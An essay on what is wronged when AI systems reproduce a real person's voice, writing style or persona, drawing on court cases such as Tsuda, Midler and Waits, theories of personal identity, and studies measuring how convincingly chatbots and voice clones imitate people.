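# What is wronged when an AI system reproduces someone's voice, manner or persona

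## The question, the terms and eight test cases

AI systems can speak in a real person's voice, write in that person's style, and converse as if they were that person. In September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled on a complaint from Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime voice actor famous for his baritone, about a TikTok account that used an AI voice like his to narrate more than 180 videos on urban legends. According to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, the defendant argued that the voice sounded like Tsuda's but wasn't his, and that the videos had not damaged his reputation. The court found that exploiting the commercial appeal of his voice this way infringed his rights.

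The defence has some merit, since Tsuda can still use his own voice. Copyright doesn't obviously help him. In an American dispute over cloned voices, the judge held that copyright protects a recording but not the abstract qualities of the voice on it, as the law firm Skadden explained in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Viewers of the TikTok videos often remarked on the resemblance, which suggests that at least some of them knew they were hearing a likeness. If the copier took nothing in the ordinary sense and perhaps fooled nobody, does the copying wrong anyone, and if so, whom and how?

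Like courts, companies that train AI systems need an answer, because they have to decide what a system should do when a user asks it to imitate someone. The system can grant the request, decline it, or condition it, which means granting it only if the user meets a requirement, such as proof of consent, a label or a limit on use. It's hard to choose sensibly among these options without a view about what is wrong with imitation.

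### Voice, manner and persona

A person's voice is their recognisable sound. Their manner is their way of writing, speaking or moving. Their persona is the whole public character that others know them by. That public can be small, such as the customers of a village pharmacist.

A copier can take someone's voice, manner or persona without taking the others. The TikTok account used Tsuda's voice to read scripts about the paranormal, whether or not he would ever have put things that way. The writing tool Grammarly did roughly the reverse. Its "expert review" function, described in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), gave paying users AI-written feedback "inspired by" named authors, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker, apparently without asking any of them. Users didn't hear King's voice, but they got, or thought they were getting,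 something of his manner and the authority of his persona. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner in March 2026 over the use of her identity. The owner withdrew the function and apologised, but maintained that her legal claims had no merit.

A digital replica is a realistic, computer-made likeness of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A digital duplicate is a partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person, such as a chatbot that answers as they would. It is partial because it recreates only some of the person's attributes, and semi-autonomous because it can act without anyone steering it, unlike a video game avatar that a player controls. Appropriation means using a person's identifying features for one's own ends without permission.

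The everyday word is "deepfake", but official definitions disagree on whether a deepfake has to deceive, as Rothman (2026) points out in *Reframing Deepfakes*. Pennsylvania's criminal statute covers only forgeries likely to make a reasonable person think they are genuine, while under Tennessee's law, liability for circulating a replica depends on whether the person it imitates authorised it. Rothman's definition requires that a deepfake appear to be an authentic recording, but not that anybody believe it. That seems the better choice here, since a definition that required deception would assume from the start that imitation is a problem only when it fools someone.

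### How systems copy people

Cloning a voice can take minutes, as Caddy reported in *Taylor Swift is trying to protect her voice from AI* (2026). The developer first trains a speech model on recordings of many people, so that it can represent how a speaker sounds separately from the words. Given a sample of a new voice, the software computes a numerical summary of its sound and can then read out any text in that voice. Copying the manner of a well-known writer can be even quicker. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of public text, and if enough of that text is by or about the writer, the user only has to type the writer's name. For people who have left little public trace, the user has to supply the material, such as ten years of text messages. The user can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the messages so that its internal settings shift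 towards the person's phrasing. Another method, retrieval, leaves the model unchanged. Software stores the messages, looks up those relevant to each new question, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer in the same way.

None of these methods deprives the person of anything they had before, but they differ in who gathers the material. The developer collected the material on a famous novelist long before any user asked for an imitation, while a user who wants to imitate a private acquaintance deliberately collects material on that one person. This difference could matter in deciding who has done the wrong, if there is one.

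### Harm, wrong and the undiscovered trespass

Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging someone means violating a claim they have against you. Harms and wrongs usually occur together, but not always. If a second bakery opens across the street and sells better bread, the first baker may lose her livelihood, but she has no complaint against her rival, who has harmed her without wronging her.

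The opposite case, in which someone is wronged but not harmed, is more controversial. Suppose that a man lets himself into your house while you are away, reads a book in your kitchen for an hour and locks up when he leaves. He breaks nothing, takes nothing and tells no one, and you never find out. Most people think that he has still wronged you, because you get to decide who comes into your house. Philosophers call this bare wronging. If the intruder has set back any interest of yours, it is an authority interest, which is an interest in having the say over what others may do, apart from any benefit or harm that follows.

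A sceptic can reply that we object to the harmless intrusion because intruders usually do cause damage or fear. That makes a strict rule against trespass a good rule, and we still feel bound by it in the odd case where breaking it does no harm. Perhaps we also can't quite believe that the man posed no risk. The defender's best answer is to ask you to imagine finding out twenty years later. You would probably think that he owed you an apology and had owed it all along. Someone who doesn't share that reaction will find bare wronging hard to accept.

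The dispute matters for imitation because, if bare wronging is real, a copier could show that the copying did no damage and still have wronged the person copied. The defendant in the Tokyo case argued that the videos had not damaged Tsuda's reputation, but that argument answers only a charge of harm.

An act is a pro tanto wrong if there is a real moral reason against it, even if stronger reasons outweigh that reason. For example, the owner's claim to an empty cabin gives a hiker caught in a blizzard a real moral reason to stay out, but the hiker may break in because the danger of freezing outweighs it. Similarly, someone who copies a person's voice, manner or persona could commit a pro tanto wrong without acting wrongly all things considered.

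### Four interests in the law of publicity

American courts have dealt with unauthorised uses of people's identities for more than a century, mainly through the appropriation tort and the right of publicity. A tort is a civil wrong for which one person can sue another, and the appropriation tort makes people liable for taking someone's name or likeness for their own use or benefit. In California's common-law version, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant used her identity without her consent, that he did so to his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that she was injured as a result. The right of publicity is the legal right to control uses, mainly commercial ones, of one's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. Some courts use appropriation for hurt feelings and publicity for lost money. Many treat the two as interchangeable, and Missouri's Supreme Court, which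 officially distinguishes them, conceded that their elements were "essentially the same". According to Rothman, almost every state recognises some claim of this sort, and no state has rejected it for living people.

Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, trace much of the confusion in this area to the fact that the right of publicity tort prohibits an act without specifying the harm it is meant to prevent. Elsewhere, the law distinguishes between harms that the same act can cause. A vicious accusation, for example, can damage a man's reputation and cause him severe distress, and there is a separate tort for each harm, with its own elements. Post and Rothman want the same treatment for appropriation, so they split the right of publicity into four interests and imagine a tort for each.

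They begin with performance. Hugo Zacchini's act consisted of flying out of a cannon into a net some 200 feet away, which took about 15 seconds. A television station filmed it at an Ohio fair over his objections and showed it on the nightly news. The US Supreme Court, which allowed his claim in 1977, compared his interest to the interests behind patents and copyright and thought it had little to do with feelings or reputation. What the law protects here is a particular thing that someone has done, separate from who they are, and the performer needn't be famous. The copy does have to derive from the actual performance. On Post and Rothman's view, a studio that digitally reworked Tom Cruise's footage from *Top Gun* to make a sequel could violate this right, and a studio that hired an actor to imitate him would not. (It isn't obvious where a voice clone falls. It comes out of recordings of performances,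 but it needn't reproduce any of them.)

Commercial value is what a person's identity can fetch on the market, and Post and Rothman find that courts protect it in three situations. The first is confusion. General Motors used Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's former name in a car advertisement, and he complained that viewers would think he endorsed the car. The second is diminishment, where a use lowers an identity's value even though it misleads nobody. The talk-show host Johnny Carson won on roughly this ground against a company selling "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. The third is unjust enrichment, where a business exploits someone's identity without paying the market rate, even if nobody is confused and the identity loses no value.

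The remaining interests are control, which concerns the autonomy of a person's personality, and dignity, which concerns insult and degradation. Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, describes these two as more concerned with redressing emotional harm. That description fits people who never learn that their persona was reproduced less well than it fits plaintiffs, who by definition know. Anyone who thinks that control matters for its own sake has to explain what people who never find out have lost.

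All four interests belong to the person copied. The list covers the people who hear or read the copy only indirectly, when their confusion costs the celebrity money. Rothman later pointed out that most right of publicity laws leave this gap, because they allow a deceptive use if the holder of the right has authorised it. A singer could agree to a fake "live" recording, and the fans it deceived would have no claim under the right of publicity.

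### Four accounts of the wrong

The philosophical accounts therefore don't match the legal interests exactly. On the property account, people own their voice, manner and persona, or at least the market value of these, and the copier takes what belongs to them. On the dignity account, the copier wrongs the person by degrading them or treating them as mere material. On the autonomy account, each person has an authority interest in how others reproduce them, and the copier overrides it even if nothing bad comes of it. On the deception account, the wrong is making people believe something false, which gives the audience, and often the person copied, a complaint.

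The false belief can take two forms. Deception about authenticity leads people to think a fabricated recording or message is the person's own. Deception about authorisation leads people who know a reproduction is artificial to think the person imitated approved it. A "made with AI" label addresses the first but may do nothing about the second, since plenty of performers license their voices.

### The eight cases

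An account of the wrong should give believable answers, for believable reasons, across a range of cases. The cases here vary in whether money changes hands, whether anyone is fooled, whether the person copied is famous, private or dead, and who is asking. Several resemble real events. Rothman mentions a fake 2025 Super Bowl advertisement for Doritos starring Will Ferrell, which neither he nor the brand had authorised, and criminals who clone a relative's voice to get money from the family. She also mentions people who have used the technology to speak again after losing their voices, and interactive replicas of the dead, which some people find creepy and others comforting.

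- The Advert: a snack company clones a well-known singer's voice and uses it to sell crisps. Nobody asked the singer, and nothing in the advert tells listeners that the voice is artificial.
- The Emergency Call: a parent picks up the phone and hears their daughter begging for money. The caller is a fraudster with a clone of her voice, and the daughter is safe and knows nothing about it.
- The Private Companion: a user builds a chatbot of an acquaintance from old messages and talks to it at home. The user shows it to nobody, and the acquaintance never learns that it exists.
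- The Labelled Insult: someone posts a clip that puts degrading words in the mouth of a private person. A clear label marks the clip as AI-made, and no viewer takes it for real.
- The Novelist's Manner: a user asks for a short story in the style of a living author and gets one that her readers would recognise as like hers. It copies none of her sentences, and her name appears nowhere on it.
- The Minister's Speech: a user asks for a comic speech in the manner of a serving government minister. The result exaggerates the minister's verbal habits and is openly a joke.
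- The Father's Voice: a daughter asks for a chatbot that talks as her dead father did, and supplies his letters and voicemails. As far as she knows, he never said whether he would have wanted it.
- The Restored Voice: a man who has lost his speech through illness asks for a clone of his own voice, so that he can talk to people with it. He has recordings from before he fell ill.

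## What makes a copy a copy of a particular person

In the Private Companion, a user builds a chatbot of an acquaintance from old messages. Call the acquaintance Ruth, and suppose the user has ten years of her messages, enough for the chatbot to make her kind of joke and misspell the words she misspells. Ruth can object to the chatbot even if it isn't her, because her complaint needs only that somebody treats its output as hers. It takes a little philosophy of personal identity to see why, since she seems to lose whether or not the chatbot is her. If it were Ruth in some real sense, its words would be hers, and she could hardly complain that someone else had falsely attributed them to her. If it isn't Ruth, the user can borrow the copier's defence from the Tokyo case, that the voice sounded like Kenjiro Tsuda's but wasn't his.

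"The same" can mean two things. Two objects are qualitatively identical if they have all the same qualities, as two newly minted coins very nearly do. They are numerically identical if they are really one object. You are numerically identical to the child in your old school photograph, although you now share few qualities with that child. Numerical identity is all or nothing, and a thing can have it only with itself, whereas any number of things can be similar to one original, in varying degrees.

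### Is the chatbot Ruth?

Theories of personal identity are meant to explain what makes someone at one time numerically identical to someone at another. John Locke's answer was consciousness, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke thought that if a prince's consciousness of his past life passed into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler. Ruth's chatbot can write "I remember when the kitchen flooded" because she once sent a message about it. But remembering the flood in Locke's sense means being conscious of it as something that happened to oneself, and the software has only her report. Even someone who thinks chatbots are conscious should accept this, since you don't acquire a friend's memory of a flood by reading her account.

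Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), developed Locke's idea into the psychological continuity theory that philosophers mostly discuss now. Besides memory, he counted other links, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of beliefs, desires and character. Someone today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if the number of links between them is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections, so an old woman can be the same person as the girl whose schooldays she has forgotten.

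The chatbot has its best chance of counting as Ruth under this theory. Parfit thought it mattered little how the links came about, and fine-tuning arguably carries some of Ruth's habits and opinions into the model through her messages. But there are far too few links, because the messages contain only what Ruth chose to type to other people. Most of her memories are missing, along with nearly all the intentions she kept to herself. Also, Ruth is still alive, and Parfit requires that the chain not branch, because one person can't be two. If the user ran the chatbot on two laptops and each copy was Ruth, the two copies would have to be the same person, yet the user could delete one and keep the other. Bernard Williams had made much the same argument in the 1950s about a man who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. The man's brother might start to seem to remember it too, and they can't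 both be Fawkes.

Parfit went on to argue that the psychological links themselves, not identity, are what matter in survival. So someone could accept that the chatbot isn't Ruth and still think it contains a small part of what matters in her survival. This might console the daughter in the Father's Voice, where no living person competes with the copy. It doesn't help the user who copied Ruth, because she has an extra reason to object if part of what matters in her survival is on somebody else's laptop.

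Eric Olson rejects this starting point. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he argues that each of us is an organism and lasts as long as its biological life, meaning its breathing, circulation and metabolism. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another head, you would stay behind with the rest of your body. On this view, known as animalism, a chatbot can't be Ruth because it isn't an organism. Other theories that tie a person to her body also rule this out. The same applies to a voice clone, because although a voice depends on the shape of a particular throat and mouth, a recording is an effect of the body and not part of it.

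Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), separates two questions that the other theories conflate. The first is whether this is the same person as that. The second, which she calls the characterisation question, is which actions, beliefs and traits are truly someone's own. She answers the second by arguing that people make themselves who they are by living out a largely unspoken life story, which they can explain when asked and which has to fit the facts. Ruth's chatbot can print her life story in the first person, but it isn't living that story, and the story isn't true of the chatbot, which was never at the wedding it describes.

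Schechtman's view explains what imitation disturbs better than the others do. If the chatbot tells its user that Ruth never forgave her brother, the user may come to believe in an episode of Ruth's story that she neither lived nor told, even though she is still the same human being.

Some philosophers give other people a larger part. Hilde Lindemann, in *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), argues that our identities consist partly of the stories through which others understand and treat us. A chatbot could take over a little of this social identity, since a user might ask it for advice, apologise to it or fall out with it. But recognition alone would not make it Ruth. In the 1550s an impostor in the French village of Artigat claimed to be the long-absent Martin Guerre and lived for about three years with Guerre's wife. Much of the village accepted him until the real Guerre came home, and a court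 had the impostor hanged. The villagers had mistaken him for Guerre, which would have been impossible if their recognition were enough to make him Guerre.

### Why attribution is enough

The user is therefore right, on any of these theories, that the chatbot isn't Ruth, but this doesn't answer Ruth's complaint. Similarly, a forger can't defend himself by pointing out that the signature on the cheque isn't the account holder's, because she objects to the bank treating a signature that isn't hers as hers.

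Attribution means treating something as a particular person's. Both the audience and the system can do this. A chatbot that introduces itself as Ruth and writes "I" attributes its output to her before the user has formed any view. Attribution also varies in strength. The parent in the Emergency Call believes that the daughter is speaking at that moment. Ruth's user doesn't believe that Ruth is speaking, but may still come away thinking that the output is her opinion of the user's divorce. Viewers of the Labelled Insult recognise the victim in the clip, but don't think the victim said the words or holds the opinion.

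Whether a clip or chatbot is a copy of a particular person depends on more than resemblance. Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Languages of Art* (1968) that a man isn't normally a representation of his twin brother, however alike they look. Similarly, someone born with a baritone like Tsuda's isn't copying Tsuda when he speaks, and a bad impression of a government minister is still an impression of that minister. In these cases, history determines who is being copied: whose recordings or messages the maker used, or whom the maker was trying to imitate.

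Audiences rarely know how a voice was produced, so they go by whom they recognise. Courts have their own tests for when a copy identifies someone. The person an audience recognises is usually the person who was copied, but not always. Suppose a company generates a new voice from a model trained on thousands of speakers, and the voice happens to sound just like a working actor. Nobody has copied her, but her clients think she is advertising a casino. It would be harsh to say that the company has already wronged her, but once it knows that listeners mistake the voice for hers, it can't justify continuing to use it by saying the resemblance is a coincidence.

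The Novelist's Manner is the opposite case. The user set out to imitate a particular author, so it is clear whose manner was copied. But her name isn't on the story, and readers who don't know her books will credit whoever posted it. Anyone who thinks the novelist has a complaint has to decide whether it rests on the user's intention to imitate her or on the fact that some readers recognise her.

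### Do copies make people less scarce?

A duplicate might be bad for Ruth even if nobody mistakes it for her. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm explore one way this might happen in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024). Many ethicists think that part of a life's value comes from its scarcity, since there is only one of each of us and we don't last long. If duplicates let the world have more of a person, they might make that person less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm offer this only as a plausible first thought, and contrast it with the view that scarcity is a tragedy because it limits how much good anyone can do.

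Danaher and Nyholm's central distinction is between two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many ends at once or indefinitely. For example, a good teacher can't tutor every pupil in the country. Intrinsic scarcity is each person's uniqueness, whatever they contribute. Even a conjoined twin who had seen nearly everything you had seen could not replace you if you died. Danaher and Nyholm argue that duplicates reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, with effects on value that vary greatly from case to case. They think duplicates do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even heighten it.

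Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, accept most of this and support the claim about intrinsic scarcity by arguing that a duplicate doesn't reproduce the person's "seat of consciousness". They also find "intrinsic scarcity" ambiguous, since it sometimes seems to mean being the only one of you and sometimes having your own point of view on the world. To separate the two meanings, they ask whether living longer would make you less intrinsically scarce. A longer life wouldn't change how many of you there are, but there would be more of your experience.

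Voinea and colleagues add an idea of their own, relational scarcity, which is the limit on how many relationships a person can keep up and how deep those can go. An influencer's duplicate can chat with every follower at once, so it eases the limit on number. It doesn't do the same for depth, because in their view a relationship has value in itself only if both people experience it, usually building up shared memories. They imagine a close friend called Eve, who talks to your duplicate while you are elsewhere. Eve isn't talking to you, and you may never know what passed between them. Likewise, the user of Ruth's chatbot gets some of the practical benefits of her company, such as jokes and a listening ear, but none of the friendship, and Ruth gets nothing.

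Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, analyses Danaher and Nyholm's argument and concludes that the idea has no support. He grants that, if true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplicating people is so simple. Sweeney (2024), in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, takes a middle position, arguing that avatars can't make human beings less scarce but that using them can undermine the value of human uniqueness.

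Lundgren seems right about the worth of persons. Scarcity raises the price of diamonds, but if a woman found out that she had an identical twin, nobody would think her life had become worth less. A copy can, however, lower the price of a person's work. In the Advert, a clone that sings for nothing may reduce the fee the singer can charge. That is a real loss, and a property account can explain it without any claim about her value as a human being.

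### How well systems imitate people in writing

Whether people attribute a copy's output to the original depends partly on how good the copy is. In an early and well-known test, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of the five 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Ordinary participants did hardly better than chance.

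GPT-3 is now very old, and Dennett had published a great deal. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a private person, a volunteer who gave them ten years of messages. They built several imitations on a small open model, mixed the imitations' replies with the volunteer's real ones, and asked judges to rank the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, ranked the top imitation above the volunteer. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. So whether an imitation passes can depend on how well the judge knows the person.

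In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute text chats and then decide whether they had been talking to someone they knew or to an AI imitation. The researchers imitated 12 people, either by fine-tuning a small open model on the person's messages or by giving a larger commercial model a sample conversation to follow. During the chat, most versions could also search a "memory", a set of summaries of the person's life.

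| Who or what was on the other end | Chats in which the participant took it for the real person |
| --- | --- |
| The real person | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set of messages, with memory | 44% |
| The same model without memory | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a sample chat, with memory | 25% |
| o1, prompted with a sample chat, with memory | 13% |
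| GPT-4o, prompted with a sample chat, with memory | 5% |

Real people convinced their own acquaintances in only 71% of chats, so the best imitation should be judged against that figure. Acquaintances detected the commercial models mostly because their messages were too polished and too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning corrected much of this in a model far smaller than those it outperformed, and the computing cost less than five dollars.

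Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ask whether a machine can imitate you better than your friends can. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with the target, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator pretending to be the target. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't just ask about shared memories like last year's birthday present. When groups of three friends played 30 rounds among themselves, the interrogators found the real target in 17, close to the 15 expected from guessing.

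The researchers then built a system to play the paper's lead author. They gave it an archive of 434,085 messages, of which he had written about 39%, along with the results of a personality test, notes on his writing habits, and an autobiography he wrote in an hour. Before each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant pieces of the archive and put them into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro with the other material. The interrogators were friends and colleagues who had known him for two to 13 years, and the researchers did not mention an AI to them.

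In ten rounds the system competed against one of the author's friends, each trying to pass for him, and the interrogator chose the system in seven. In 20 rounds it competed against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author in 13. These samples are too small to rank the author above the system or the system above his friends. Coin tosses would produce a result at least as lopsided as seven out of ten about a third of the time (p = 0.34), and one at least as lopsided as 13 out of 20 about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The author was also handling two chats at once in the rounds he played, which may have made him less convincing. When the researchers asked at the end, 14 of the 20 participants said they hadn't suspected that any player might be an AI, which is perhaps more telling than the interrogators' choices.

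People who realized they were talking to the system often said it exaggerated the author's habits. It used too many emojis and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. One friend accused it of incompetence and became suspicious when it didn't reply, because the author would have pushed back.

All of these experiments used models well behind today's, so current systems can probably do better. The judges were also looking for a fake, unlike someone who gets an ordinary message from Ruth's number.

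### How well systems imitate voices

Voice clones are more convincing copies than chatbots, at least to people who don't know the speaker. In the larger of two good recent experiments, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener confused two real people with similar voices in only 11% of trials, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

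A separate group of 300 people heard single clips and had to say which were AI-generated. They identified the clones correctly 61% of the time and the real voices 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), listeners were even worse at telling the two apart. They called clones human in 58% of trials and real recordings human in 62%. When the researchers added artificial voices that weren't clones of anyone, the figures rose to 70% and 72%.

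The parent in the Emergency Call knows the daughter's voice much better than these listeners knew anyone's, which should help. But nobody in these experiments was frightened or in a hurry.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible effects of a cloned voice, according to how much of the person it evokes. The voice might merely remind listeners of someone (identity activation), lead them to credit an artificial character with some of that person's traits (trait transfer), or bring back their whole impression of the person (person reconstruction).

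One study tested whether a clone of someone's voice also conveys their personality. 17 students rated their lecturer's personality from memory and then rated an animated character that spoke in a clone of the lecturer's voice or of a stranger's. The study was repeated online with 65 followers of two social media creators. Using the real person's voice barely moved the character's ratings towards that person's. Among the students, the gap narrowed for likability and agreeableness. Among the followers, it narrowed only for extraversion, from 1.19 points to 1.02. Listeners recognised the voice, though they often said it wasn't quite right, and judged the character largely on other things, such as its stiff face.

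The character read out neutral sentences and trivia, so it never expressed a view that anyone could mistake for the lecturer's. The experiment suggests that a familiar voice can identify someone while conveying very little about what they are like. It didn't test what would happen if the clone said something students might attribute to the lecturer, such as a prediction that half the class would fail.

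### Recognisable and wrong

Ruth's chatbot will produce opinions, and the user will take them as a guide to hers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, provide the best evidence on how accurate that guide is likely to be. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background, and made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model all of that person's answers. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared what each person said with what the twin predicted.

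On one measure, Peng and colleagues score a twin's accuracy by how close its answer is to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.63 for random answers. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, region and party, did as well as the full twin.

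The other measure is correlation across people, which is high when those who agree with a statement more than others do have twins who also agree with it more than other twins do. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. With only the demographic facts, the correlation was 0.15. An earlier study of twins based on interviews reported a much higher figure, but it correlated answers across questions for each person. That's an easier test, since a model can do well by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everyone agrees with.

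These twins came from surveys, and a decade of messages might reveal more about someone. Still, the result suggests that if the user asks Ruth's chatbot about something she never discussed in writing, the model will probably answer with a stereotype, giving the views that people of her age and politics tend to hold in Ruth's phrasing.

Guo and colleagues found a similar split within the chatbots. Fine-tuning on the volunteer's messages mainly improved the style, while retrieving old messages did more for opinions and preferences. When asked whether they preferred big cities or small ones, the volunteer began, "Big cities. You get to meet all kinds of people". The model that had only the fine-tuning wrote, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!" Its reply had the tone of a casual chat but left out the volunteer's opinion. Asked about films, one system built from the volunteer's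 messages answered mostly action and fantasy, and another answered mostly science fiction, so at least one was wrong. The systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval did best overall, so builders can narrow the gap, but the friends could still tell the difference.

Old opinions can also make a copy less accurate. When Guo and colleagues gave their best system more of the volunteer's past, its replies came closer to the real ones until it had about eight years of material, and then got slightly worse. The volunteer of ten years ago was numerically the same person, but had changed too much since then to be a good guide to the present one. A chatbot made from Ruth's old messages may likewise resemble her as she used to be, not as she is now.

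People recognise one another more by manner than by views. In the Personal Imitation Game, most groups of friends relied on word choice, typing habits, and how diligent or outgoing the other player seemed, and they rarely mentioned values or preferences. Similarly, you know a friend's voice on the phone before they express an opinion. If a copy has Ruth's manner, people are therefore likely to accept whatever views the model generates as hers. If she doesn't hold those views, the copy can do her much more damage than a clumsy one that expresses the same views, because nobody takes the clumsy one seriously.

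Better models may well close this gap. If Ruth's chatbot always gave the answer she would have given, it would no longer misrepresent her, but it would still only be predicting an answer she hasn't given. She might have changed her mind halfway through the sentence, or refused to answer. She may even have held that exact opinion of the user for ten years and taken care never to mention it. The accurate chatbot would then reveal an opinion she had kept private, which an inaccurate one couldn't do.

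## Sound-alikes, style and satire

Decades before voice cloning, American courts had to decide whether a company takes something from a singer when it hires someone else to sound like her. The imitator uses her own voice and copies no recording, so the original singer can complain only that the company has used her identity. The judges who accepted this complaint soon disagreed about which cases it should cover.

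### Midler, Waits and White

In the 1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford television commercial. Her manager said no. The agency had a licence to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture, but people told Midler it sounded exactly like her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed her claim. It held that advertisers commit a tort if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell something.

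Midler's claim succeeded under California's common law because the agency had sought an attribute of her identity. The judges asked why it had approached her if her voice had no value to it. The state's publicity statute also mentions voices, but the judges read it as covering only a person's actual voice. The voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, so the court did not hold that Ford had used Midler's.

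Tom Waits, who sings in a famous rasp, refused on principle to do commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay wanted to advertise a new flavour of Doritos on the radio with a jingle modelled on a Waits song that makes fun of salesmen. Its agency had the jingle sung by Stephen Carter, a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate his voice. A jury awarded Waits more than $2 million, most of it in punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of the award in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Waits also won on false endorsement, the theory that listeners would think he approved of the product. The trial judge had given the jury a demanding test, under which people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed that he was singing, not just been reminded of him.

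In *White v. Samsung*, decided the same year, the same court required much less. Samsung had run a magazine advert showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, with a caption about the longest-running game show in 2012. Vanna White turned the letters on the real show. The advert didn't use her name, face or voice, and nobody could have thought she had posed for it. The court still allowed her claim, holding that the common law protects a celebrity's identity however an advertiser evokes it. The majority worried that if judges listed the protected features, clever advertisers would find one that wasn't on the list.

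When the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski argued in a dissent that people still quote that the letter board, not the wig or the gown, made readers think of White, so the decision had given her a right over what she did for a living. Copyright has limits that let other people build on existing work, such as fair use and the freedom to borrow ideas. Kozinski complained that the new right had no such limits, although artists and comedians constantly need to remind audiences of famous people.

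Kozinski seems right about White, because people can't reasonably claim control over everything that brings them to mind. White would have lost under the test the Waits jury applied. Midler and Waits could point to listeners who thought they were hearing the real singer in the advert, whereas White's audience was only reminded of her.

### The AI disputes

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice called Sky that reminded many people of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. According to Johansson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her to voice the system in September 2023, and she declined. He contacted her agent again two days before the company demonstrated its new model in May 2024, and around the demonstration he posted "her". OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress's natural voice and that it had cast her before approaching Johansson. Scientific American's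 *Who Owns Your Voice in the Age of AI?* reported that the company still suspended the voice out of respect for Johansson's concerns.

OpenAI's approach to Johansson looks like Young & Rubicam's approach to Midler, but if OpenAI had already chosen the other actress, its later offer to Johansson doesn't show that it had gone looking for a substitute. Altman's post is harder to defend, because a company can arrive at a resemblance innocently and then exploit it in its marketing.

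David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, went to court over the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, a tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. In autumn 2024 a former colleague had emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene thought the male host sounded just like him, down to the "uhhs" and "likes" he had spent years trying to cut out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026). Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor.

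Greene's *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on a forensic company's comparison of the two voices. The company's software gave 53–60% confidence, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had trained the system on Greene. It found little or no similarity between the artificial host and other presenters at NPR, Greene's old network. At most, this shows that the host resembles Greene in particular, and not just the network's house style. An actor who happened to sound like Greene would presumably get a high score too, so the test is weak evidence of training. Listeners disagreed about whom the host sounded like. Several online guesses named Greene, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that others named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of a comedy podcast.

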